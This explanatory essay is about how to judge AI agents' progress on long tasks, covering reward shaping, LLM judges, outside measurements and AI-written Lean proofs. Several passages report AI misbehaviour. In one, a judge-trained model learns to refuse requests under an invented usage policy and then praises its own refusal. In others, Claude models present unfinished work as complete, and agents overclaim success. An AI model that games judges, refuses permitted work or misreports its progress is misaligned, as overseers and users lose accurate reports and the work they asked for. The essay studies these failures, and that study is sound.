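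Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 how to give bonuses that don't distort the goal. Their method starts with a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, such as the share of customer records an agent has moved. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

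[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero once the task has ended, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every way of doing the task from that starting point. The bonuses can speed up learning, but they can't change which way of acting is best.

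For example, suppose γ = 1 and an agent has moved 40% of the records, then 20% after a setback, then 70% when the task ends. Its bonuses are 0.4, −0.2, 0.5 and finally −0.7, which add up to zero. If the trainer rewarded advances without penalizing setbacks, the agent could collect unlimited bonuses by moving the same records back and forth. If the trainer left out the final −0.7, the agent would be rewarded for ending the task in a state that looks advanced, even if the work was useless.

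This protection applies only to the goal that the final reward expresses. If a learned judge's score replaces the final reward, the bonuses still cancel, but training now favours whatever the judge scores highest. Suppose an honest report on unfinished work deserves 0.6 and an embellished one deserves 0.5. If the judge gives the honest report 0.6 and the embellished one 0.8, training will favour the embellished one. If the judge also scores each step on how convincing it sounds, those scores may not be differences in any potential, so they needn't cancel. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that models can learn to add transition words and other outward signs of rigour without the reasoning behind them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

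### Training with a judge when there is no verifier

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when a judge supplies the whole reward. They treated the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard and trained smaller judges to imitate them. They then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges and used gpt-oss-120b to grade those models' outputs.

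When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, their scores kept rising during training while the large model's scores began to fall. With judges that reasoned first, the large model's scores rose too. But one of the trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to get high scores by refusing the user's request, making up a usage policy that prohibited it, and adding an assessment of its own answer that called the refusal appropriate. On the creative-writing part of a public test judged by GPT-4.1, this model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

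Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the judges' instructions to prevent such tricks. They had also compared the judges with the large model on a fixed set of answers. The gap between the two kinds of judge was fairly small there, so the comparison did little to predict how differently they would perform in training.

The made-up self-assessment matters most for progress reports, because it shows that training can teach a model to praise its own work falsely when praise raises the score. However, the models were small, and a person would probably have noticed the trick immediately. The experiment also doesn't show that this kind of training caused the false self-assessments of commercial agents.

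### The case for "apparent-success-seeking"

Ryan Greenblatt argued in April 2026 that training has had a similar effect on leading commercial models. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he describes "apparent-success-seeking", a broad tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects it is a mixture of habits that earned rewards in training, mainly because of poor grading on tasks that are hard to check. He doesn't think the models are carrying out a deliberate plan.

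Most of Greenblatt's evidence comes from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its jobs could be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model presented the old code as deliberately kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

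In another case, the model reported that the task was done even though a script for setting up new computers had printed errors. It also tended to skip difficult parts of a task that a program could not easily check. One would expect this if graders in training had often missed such gaps.

The quick admissions suggest that some false reports aren't mistaken estimates, since the model could apparently tell that the work was unfinished. But being asked whether it finished may have led the model to look through its record for gaps, which it might not have done when writing its summary.

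Greenblatt offers other explanations for several of his examples. A model may misunderstand a complicated requirement, or keep a useless dataset because deleting a user's files is risky. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window filled, perhaps because runs that exceeded the limit had failed in training. Opus 4.6, which has a window five times as large, left tasks badly incomplete much less often. Greenblatt also acknowledges that long, unsupervised runs on hard tasks make these problems more common. He gives few counts, and he has no data on how Anthropic graded its training tasks.

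In OverclaimBench, models falsely claimed to have done a complete review, which supports his description of the behaviour. The telecom test fits his account less well, because most of the wrong labels in the middle of a job understated the agent's progress, and a general tendency to look successful should have led to overstating it. The tendency might mainly affect final reports, which would make sense if graders mostly read those, but neither test was designed to check this.

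Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would become much rarer within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work isn't much easier than doing it.

### Reading earlier mistakes

A language model continues the text in its context, which on a long task includes its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of these mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total.

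Small error rates compound over a long run even if accuracy per step stays the same. In the experiment, accuracy per step also fell as the run continued. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Making the models larger didn't reduce this effect.

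When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier turns.

Reasoning models do worse when the earlier mistake concerns the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions, told them to check each draft, and asked for a new answer. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each:

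| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost only a few points, and with so few problems, those differences could be due to chance. In a number puzzle given only to the open models, the new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong drafts than solutions written from scratch were. Telling the models that a draft was wrong didn't remove the harm. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell, whereas taking a majority vote among independent answers improved it.

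*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found larger drops in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the conversation contained earlier mistakes, their performance fell by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and by 40% on coding. The coding test used only problems that each model had already failed once, which may make the effect look larger than it would be on ordinary work. Training smaller models on conversations with deliberately inserted errors improved their performance in such conditions by 43–60% over ordinary training.

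These studies can be consistent with the Qwen3 result. In the running-total task, the model has nothing to copy from its old answers, because each turn requires a different number. But a model revising a wrong draft of the same solution can copy the draft's whole approach, and an agent revising its own report or program is usually in that situation.

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* raises an objection to simple versions of this explanation. If errors caused more errors, agents should fail at a rising rate during a run, but the fitted failure rate falls. The rate could be falling because the hardest tasks drop out first. Suppose half of 100 tasks have a 50% chance of failing each hour and half have a 10% chance. In the first hour, 30 of the 100 fail. In the second, about 17 of the remaining 70 fail, so the rate falls from 30% to 24% although no task has become less likely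 to fail. A falling average can therefore hide some self-conditioning, though probably not a very strong effect.

### Trusting the record

A false record of success may be more harmful to current agents than a visible mistake. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents in the middle of tasks in simulated everyday apps, just after they had changed a database. The researchers then kept the change or undid it, and made the log report either success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there and completed this share of the tasks:

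| | Log reports success | Log reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |

Both models did better when the log was true. This pattern met the study's stricter statistical standard in six of eight models. Truth was not the only difference between the two messages, because the success message sometimes included useful details, such as the identifier of a sent email. The researchers also created the mismatches between the log and the database themselves. In the original runs, every change logged as successful was in the database.

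In a second task, agents filled in a plan, such as a week's meals, by looking up the right value for each slot. They declared the job done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those runs (37%), the plan contained a wrong value that the log had confirmed as set. The confirmation showed only that the agent had saved the value, but an agent can easily mistake this for evidence that the value is right.

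Pakhomov and colleagues also tested two ways of correcting these records while the wrong value remained in the plan. A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised the share of upcoming slots filled correctly to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the log as if the agent had set the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The two corrections differed in several ways, including where the right value appeared and who seemed to have written it. Still, the drop suggests that the agent wasn't simply copying any answer it could see, since the rewritten log also showed the right value. The rewritten log may have lowered the share by making the remaining work look finished.

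### Judging progress in hindsight

An agent can also misjudge a choice because its consequences haven't appeared yet. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asked models to choose between ways of continuing a long task. On average, they were less accurate when a choice took longer to prove good or bad. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. Both models reasoned longest about the kind of choice they most often got wrong. The paper suggests that they recognise hard choices but lack the evidence to judge them, which appears only in later work. They may also lack the experience a skilled person would use to predict that work.

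*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* compared progress estimates made during a task with those made afterwards. In a simulated online shop, agents had to find and buy a product that matched a description. When they had to estimate their progress before every action, a DeepSeek model's success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one run, the agent mistook an available colour option for one already selected and put its progress at 80%.

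The researchers then gave the same models completed runs, along with their results, and had them label the progress at each step. When the researchers gave the models these labelled runs as examples before asking for estimates, success rates rose to 59.6% and 47.3%.

In one control, replacing the agents' own estimates with random percentages and made-up reasons also lowered success, so part of the harm may come from showing the model any unreliable estimate. In another, showing the example runs with random labels gave the two models success rates of 57.8% and 45.3%. With accurate labels, each model's rate was about two points higher, a difference that could be chance in a test of a few hundred tasks. Asking for estimates doesn't always lower success. It raised one small Qwen model's success rate from 12.5% to 16.4%, though the rate rose just as much with random percentages.

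Hindsight labels were more useful for training. After each run, the agent reviewed it, gave every step a new progress estimate p, and received a bonus proportional to the change in p from one step to the next. It also received rewards for the real outcome and for estimates during the task that matched the later ones. On the shopping task, this raised success rates by 5.8 to 11.6 percentage points over the corresponding training method without it, depending on model size. The estimates also better separated runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

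If we ignore discounting, the progress bonuses add up to a multiple of the difference between the last estimate and the first. In the scheme of Ng, Harada and Russell, the final bonus subtracts the last estimate, but no bonus does that here, so an agent could gain by rating the end of its own run too highly. Knowing the real outcome when the agent makes that estimate should limit this.

*Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026) uses hindsight to find the point in a run where an agent can no longer do the work reliably. A copy of the same model with extra information then acts as the teacher for the agent's decisions around that point. This training needs finished runs with trustworthy results, which for the lidar task could mean waiting until a carmaker has bought the new sensor.

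## Does a separate judge or an outside measurement help?

Since agents often misjudge their own progress, a developer may want something else to judge it. Suppose an agent keeps changing a company's sign-up page to attract more customers. The harness could keep every change the agent calls an improvement. It could have a second model judge each change from the agent's record of messages, files and edits. Or it could count how many visitors sign up, which the record doesn't show.

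### An experiment with a sign-up page

Hyundoo Park and Byungho Choi compared these three arrangements in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (July 2026). They kept the agent, its tools and the task the same, and varied only how the harness decided whether to accept a change. In each cycle, the agent edited the landing page, the sign-up steps or the marketing text. The harness published accepted changes, undid rejected ones, and gave the agent the verdict. Each arrangement had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all.

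A program simulated visitors instead of using real customers. It calculated their chance of signing up from whether the page had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of sign-up steps, and the length of the text. The program reused the same simulated visitors throughout a run, so random differences between visitors couldn't make an improvement look like a loss.

The agent could have cheated if it had reached this program, so Park and Choi ran the two on separate networks with no connection between them. The program could read the agent's page, but the agent couldn't read the program's results. Before each run, Park and Choi put a secret string on the program's side and confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch it, even with the exact address. In every cycle, they also searched the agent's output and files for the string, and they never found it.

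The second model was stronger than the agent. It read the complete files, the latest edits and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could make the page heavier and put visitors off.

The page started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The table gives averages over three runs:

| What decided | Changes accepted, out of 6 | Accepted changes with no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
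|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A second model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Across the three arrangements, the agent called every change an improvement, but 56% of the changes brought no gain or did harm, so its verdicts didn't show which changes helped. The 0% in the last row is by design, because that arrangement accepted only measured gains.

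In one run where the agent judged its own work, the first three changes removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The next three added customer praise and an email box, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent had used up the obvious improvements, and its remaining ideas sounded just as good but didn't increase sign-ups.

Of the changes the second model accepted, 44% were regressions, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. It accepted a restyled opening section that reduced sign-ups by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it judged that they had broken some links, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. It could calculate the page's size from the files, but the files didn't show how strongly visitors would react to a larger page.

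Park and Choi then set a task that a judge could check from the page itself. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The second model accepted only changes that brought the page closer to these requirements. When the agent judged its own changes, half of those it accepted still brought no gain. The second model's errors on the first task therefore probably came from missing information, while the agent's approval was unreliable even when the information was available.

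This is a small pilot with one agent model. The 44% is four of nine accepted changes and the 38% is three of eight improvements. These counts are too small to show that the second model did better than chance. Park and Choi also chose the formula for sign-ups, and a formula that rewarded customer praise would have made the second model look better. In their defence, they cite research on real websites, where by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help.

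They also changed a definition from their draft plan, which had counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. Under that definition, all three arrangements would have scored 0% on the sign-up task, because every useless change that the harness accepted did harm. Counting harmful changes makes more sense, but the headline comparison depends on it.

### Six weeks of accepted work

The idea for the experiment came from a real consumer website that an agent had worked on for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The agent's loop judged its own cycles and accepted any that produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero.

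The agent noticed the stagnation, but a description of the stagnation could count as new analysis. After a separate process began checking real results and rejecting cycles that had none, the agent moved from analysing the site to releasing changes. This is a single case, and the criterion and the judge changed at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered.

### Refusing to let an agent stop

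An outside check can also decide when an agent is allowed to finish. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, studied tasks with a target number of items. The verified count is the number of different items that a verifier has accepted, so submitting an item twice adds nothing. The reported count is whatever the agent says. The error in the report is

|reported count − verified count| / target

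An agent that reports 50 of 50 items when the verifier has accepted 40 has an error of 0.2.

In one set of tasks, agents had to find between 10 and 100 matching items in software projects. In another, they had to finish between 3 and 20 small pieces of data work, such as checking the columns of a table. Cai and colleagues compared three harnesses, using three GPT models and two agent programs:

| Harness | Search tasks completed | Data tasks completed |
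|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3–31% | 0% |
| Refuses to stop before the verified count reaches the target | 3–47% | 0% |
| Also keeps track of finished and unfinished items | 69–78% | 25–50% |

Keeping the agents running longer helped little because they spent the extra time repeating themselves. With GPT-5.4 in one of the agent programs, duplicates made up 66% of submissions under the standard harness and 74% under the harness that kept the agent running. The third harness removed duplicates and sent the agent to search pages it hadn't seen or items it hadn't finished.

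Removing duplicates alone didn't raise the success rate above that of the harness that only prevented stopping. In a test with GPT-4.1, tracking which search pages the agent had seen raised the success rate to 44%, and the full system reached 72%. The full system also used items from earlier searches, so the harness did part of the agent's work.

In the data tasks, none of the standard runs ended with a false claim of completion. Most ran out of steps, and the others stopped early without claiming to have finished. A harness that blocks false claims can't help much with failures like these.

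Commercial agents also had trouble with high counts. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine tasks with 50 items but only three of nine with 100. Telling them to keep a checklist didn't help. Newer models may do better, but with any model the method needs a verifier that can check each item during the work, and none exists for "useful ideas for cheaper lidar".

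### How well models judge long runs

A model judge can agree closely with people when the criteria are specific. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the same answer as human judges on 96% of 941 rubric decisions about agents' work.

Judging whether a long run met its instructions is harder, because a small mistake can be easy to miss. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of similar computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. The researchers then swapped the instructions within a pair, so that each recording showed someone competently doing the wrong task. In one example, the instructions asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon and then coloured and exported it correctly.

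On the harder recordings, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the record. It accepted 72% of the correct recordings and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, for an average of 80.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the easier recordings it averaged 92.6%. Lù and colleagues had selected the harder ones because three other models often misjudged them, so the judge would probably do better than 80.9% on ordinary runs. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points, but Qwen 3.6 27B scored 7 points lower with tools than when it received the whole record at once.

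Current judges are much better at recognising finished work than at recognising progress. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, had people label every step of 305 computer tasks and compared the labels with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows agreement with the human labels on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Did this step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
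| Did this step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

Some subgoals were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. People labelled 15.3% of cases as impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 9.7% as impossible without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. A supervisor who relied on this judge to decide when to give up would often continue too long.

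A judge's consistency is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a model judged 2,160 short customer-service conversations in which agents could change a database. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with a check of the final database on only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had made a change that company policy prohibited, and the judge approved at least 10 of the 11.

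A stronger judge approved six. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agents had handled correctly. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. But the rule needed an answer key, which a working business usually doesn't have.

Confident language seems to be one reason that judges miss failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five older models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on conversations in which the agent claimed success. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.65 at telling false claims from true ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A simple word-counting program trained on correctly labelled examples scored 0.83. The judges gave higher completion scores when the agent used phrases such as "successfully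 updated", whether or not it had updated anything.

False claims were also rarer when someone else could check the result. They made up almost half of the failures in Advani's airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in phone support, where the simulated customer could see whether the phone worked. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's check may not explain the whole difference.

A judge can get closer to an outside measurement if it can open the files or applications that the agent changed. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this access raised judges' accuracy scores by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72 out of 1. A program may do better where it can inspect the result directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that checked an application's final state agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge that read the agent's record and screenshots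 agreed with them on 95.

On open-ended work, people may disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with a model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had experts and a model score plans for scientific experiments. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 and 0.72, and the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.65. A model judge may therefore be about as reliable as a second expert, but that is a low standard for deciding whether to abandon a month of work.

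### Preference for their own output

A judge may also be too generous to its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, so they knew which outputs had failed. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the output was their own. On health questions with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

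Hiding the author's name from the judge doesn't seem to help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Neither revealing which model wrote each answer nor removing the rubric made much difference.

Some earlier studies probably exaggerated the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer really is better. Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at failures. Both studies that found a bias used single answers, and there is less evidence for long runs. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked four other models above itself, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a smaller bias.

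### When the outside measurement is poor or late

An outside measurement can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In the sign-up experiment, the agent once removed the step in which customers confirm their email addresses. Sign-ups rose by seven, so the change counted as an improvement. The second model rejected it because it would let in unverified accounts, and a real company might well do the same. Park and Choi counted the rejection as a mistake, so the second model's 38% error rate on real improvements depends partly on accepting sign-ups as the goal.

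A strict rule also blocks useful work that doesn't immediately raise the number. Repairing untidy code may add no sign-ups this week, and a redesign may lower them before it raises them. Park and Choi suggest requiring measured results only after the number has stayed flat for some time, though they didn't test this.

Real measurements are also noisy, unlike the simulated one. Suppose 5% of visitors sign up and a change to the page would raise this to 5.5%. With 1,000 visitors to each version, the better version would get fewer sign-ups about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need roughly 31,000 visitors to each version. With 1,000 visitors a day in total, the test would take two months, while an agent could propose another change within the hour.

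The lidar company may wait a year for a carmaker's order. It can check the price of parts sooner, but by that measure a cheap sensor that no carmaker buys would still count as progress. An outside measurement is clearly better than a judge when it is close to the goal, quick to get and hard for the agent to influence. If it lacks one of these qualities, the company needs other evidence too.

### Expert review, scored forecasts and several judges

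An expert can inspect the work on a fixed schedule, so the review doesn't depend on the agent asking for help. The expert should look at the work before reading the agent's summary. In *OSWorld-Pro*, reviewers labelled each run before they saw the first annotator's labels, which kept those labels from influencing them.

Expert time is expensive. Reviewers of the swapped recordings in *AgentHorizon* took 15 minutes each on average to decide whether the person had followed the instructions. People took 5 to 20 hours per task, and over 5,000 hours in total, to label every step in *OSWorld-Pro*, while GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the whole set for about $250. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that scoring answers cost $78 with a model and would cost an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 with people.

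The best interval depends on what a delay costs. Suppose a review of the lidar project costs £400, the agent takes a wrong turn every 50 days on average, and each day of work after a wrong turn wastes £400. With a review every T days, a wrong turn lasts T/2 days on average, so the total cost per day is

400/T + (1/50) × 400 × T/2 = 400/T + 4T

This total is lowest at T = 10, when the company spends £40 a day on reviews and loses £40 a day to wrong turns. The calculation assumes that the expert catches every wrong turn. If the expert misses half of them at each review, a wrong turn lasts 15 days on average instead of five, and the loss rises to £120 a day.

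Forecasts cost less at the time. The agent could state a 70% chance that a supplier will quote under £250 by Friday. Once the answer is known, the company can calculate the Brier score:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the agent scores 0.09 if the quote arrives and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and over many forecasts an agent gets the lowest average by stating the true probabilities.

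The main drawback is the wait for enough results. If events that an agent calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time, the company needs the results of about 36 such forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting this overconfidence. Someone other than the agent should also choose the questions, because an agent could build a good record on easy ones. Even then, accurate forecasts about suppliers' quotes don't show that the agent can predict what carmakers will buy.

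Adding more model judges is easy, but their mistakes tend to coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. In the main test φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The best single model did as well as the whole panel or better, and when all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

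A company that uses nine such judges therefore pays for nine opinions but gets the equivalent of roughly two independent ones. Kohli tested short questions, so the numbers may differ for long agent runs. Judges that use different evidence might share fewer mistakes. For the lidar project, one model could read the agent's record, an engineer could test the sensor, and a buyer at a carmaker could say whether the carmaker would consider ordering it.

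## Why is progress easier to judge in mathematics and coding, and where does that end?

A program can check a finished mathematical proof almost beyond doubt, and software tests catch many faults within minutes. By contrast, no single check can settle whether a design for cheaper lidar is good, so a company developing one needs several imperfect ways to judge it. The checks in mathematics and software work best on finished pieces of work and are much less informative about how much work remains on an unfinished one.

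### How a computer checks a proof

Lean, which dates from 2013, is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. According to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it saves mathematicians much of the work of rechecking proofs by hand. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's language. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms, and rejects any step that doesn't, however confident its author is.

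The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Experts still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. In April 2025, Logan's forum post *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2025) announced a Lean file on that problem that compiled with no gaps. The problem stayed open for another 19 months. A file can compile and still prove little if, for example, its definitions don't mean what their names suggest.

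Lean also accepts unfinished proofs. The author types "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean issues a warning but lets later steps use the unproved statement as if it were proved. If Lean accepts the rest of the proof, the theorem is guaranteed to hold as long as the unproved statements do. Different people or agents can work on different gaps at the same time.

The number of gaps left in a proof doesn't measure how much work remains. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. An agent could split this into 50 gaps, one for each even number from 4 to 100 and one for all the larger even numbers. It could fill the first 49 in seconds. The file would then be 98% complete by number of gaps, but the last gap contains practically the whole problem, which mathematicians have failed to solve for more than 250 years.

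The count can also rise when the work is going well, as when an agent splits one hard gap into six easy ones. Worse, a gap may be impossible to fill. If the agent replaces the last gap with the claim that every even number above 100 is the sum of two primes below 50, Lean will confirm that Goldbach's conjecture follows. But two primes below 50 add up to at most 94, so the claim is false.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

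In August 2026, a team of Claude agents used marked gaps on a very large scale when they had to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, partly with Richard Taylor, and the agents worked from a version of that proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how they divided the proof into separate statements on a shared platform. Agents could prove a statement using the statements directly below it, even if those hadn't been proved yet, and the platform checked each proof separately.

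The agents finished in about eleven days, with 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code. People set priorities now and then but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal.

The running total of proved theorems is a less reliable measure of progress than it looks. When it passed 10,000 on the sixth day, nobody could tell that this was about a third of the final total, 29,511. The total dipped on the seventh day because the agents had rearranged the links between statements, even though they hadn't lost any work. Two of the deepest parts remained incomplete until the final minute, when the proof of one last statement completed both of them and the whole theorem.

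The agents' forecasts were sometimes badly wrong. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major part, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step estimated at "weeks" took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. They also underestimated some work. One agent expected a lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one, to take days, but another then noticed that it depended on a theorem estimated at months.

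Claude chose most of the published excerpts, often because they were striking, so we can't infer from them how common such errors were. But they show that agents can write correct proofs while badly misjudging how much work remains. These misjudgements did limited damage because the platform checked proofs without relying on anyone's forecast.

False statements were a greater danger, since an agent could spend days trying to prove one. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before any agent worked on it. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma because the reviewer had reasoned about one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed that case and found the counterexample before any agent had started a proof.

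### Tao's argument about partial progress

Wiles's proof gave the agents a route to follow. On an unsolved problem, somebody also has to recognise which intermediate results are worth having. The mathematician Terence Tao doubted in March 2026 that AI tools could do this, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Terence Tao* that they "either succeed or they fail".

Tao compared open problems to cliffs of unknown height in the dark, and AI tools to machines that can jump two metres. They could clear the lowest walls, including some that nobody had climbed, but they couldn't jump partway up, "reach some handhold, stay there, pull other people up" and try again from there. Each new session also started without anything learned in the last one.

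Tao's evidence came largely from a list of about 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI had helped solve about 50 of them, and nearly all of those had almost no earlier literature. In systematic trials, Tao said, a tool solved perhaps 1% or 2% of the problems it attempted, though the successes got most of the publicity.

He also told Patel that "we don't have a way of evaluating partial progress" comparable to the way people can evaluate whether a tool has solved a problem outright. An AI tool could learn to hold an intermediate position without anybody learning to score one, so later evidence can count against his claim about the tools' abilities without refuting his claim about measurement.

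### An intermediate position, five months later

The first claim began to look out of date in August 2026, when an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on the line.

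Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. It still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%.

In Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), the subagent that made the breakthrough had instructions to put an upper limit on how many zeros could lie off the line. After about fifty minutes, it concluded that the quantity it was meant to measure was zero everywhere a computer could check, so that approach was unproductive. It later used the same mathematical object to count zeros on the line instead, and found an argument that at least half of all the zeros lie there. A follow-up run the next morning built on this argument and reached two thirds.

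That is close to the handhold Tao described. The agent reached a position short of the goal, wrote it down, and another run continued from there.

The agents were less sure of their result. The subagent marked it "PARTIAL", asked for referees, and listed "Too strong to be new" as the first reason to doubt it. The Claude instance in charge replied, "my prior is that it's wrong". This doubt was reasonable at first, since most surprising claims about the Riemann hypothesis are wrong, but Claude had underrated the most valuable result of the night. Subagents then reviewed the argument, looked for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked it, and Claude helped write a Lean version.

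The percentage was a poor measure of how close the work was to proving the hypothesis. Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a full proof. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would have left the question open, because the percentage is a limit over infinitely many zeros and allows exceptions. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, although there are infinitely many squares.

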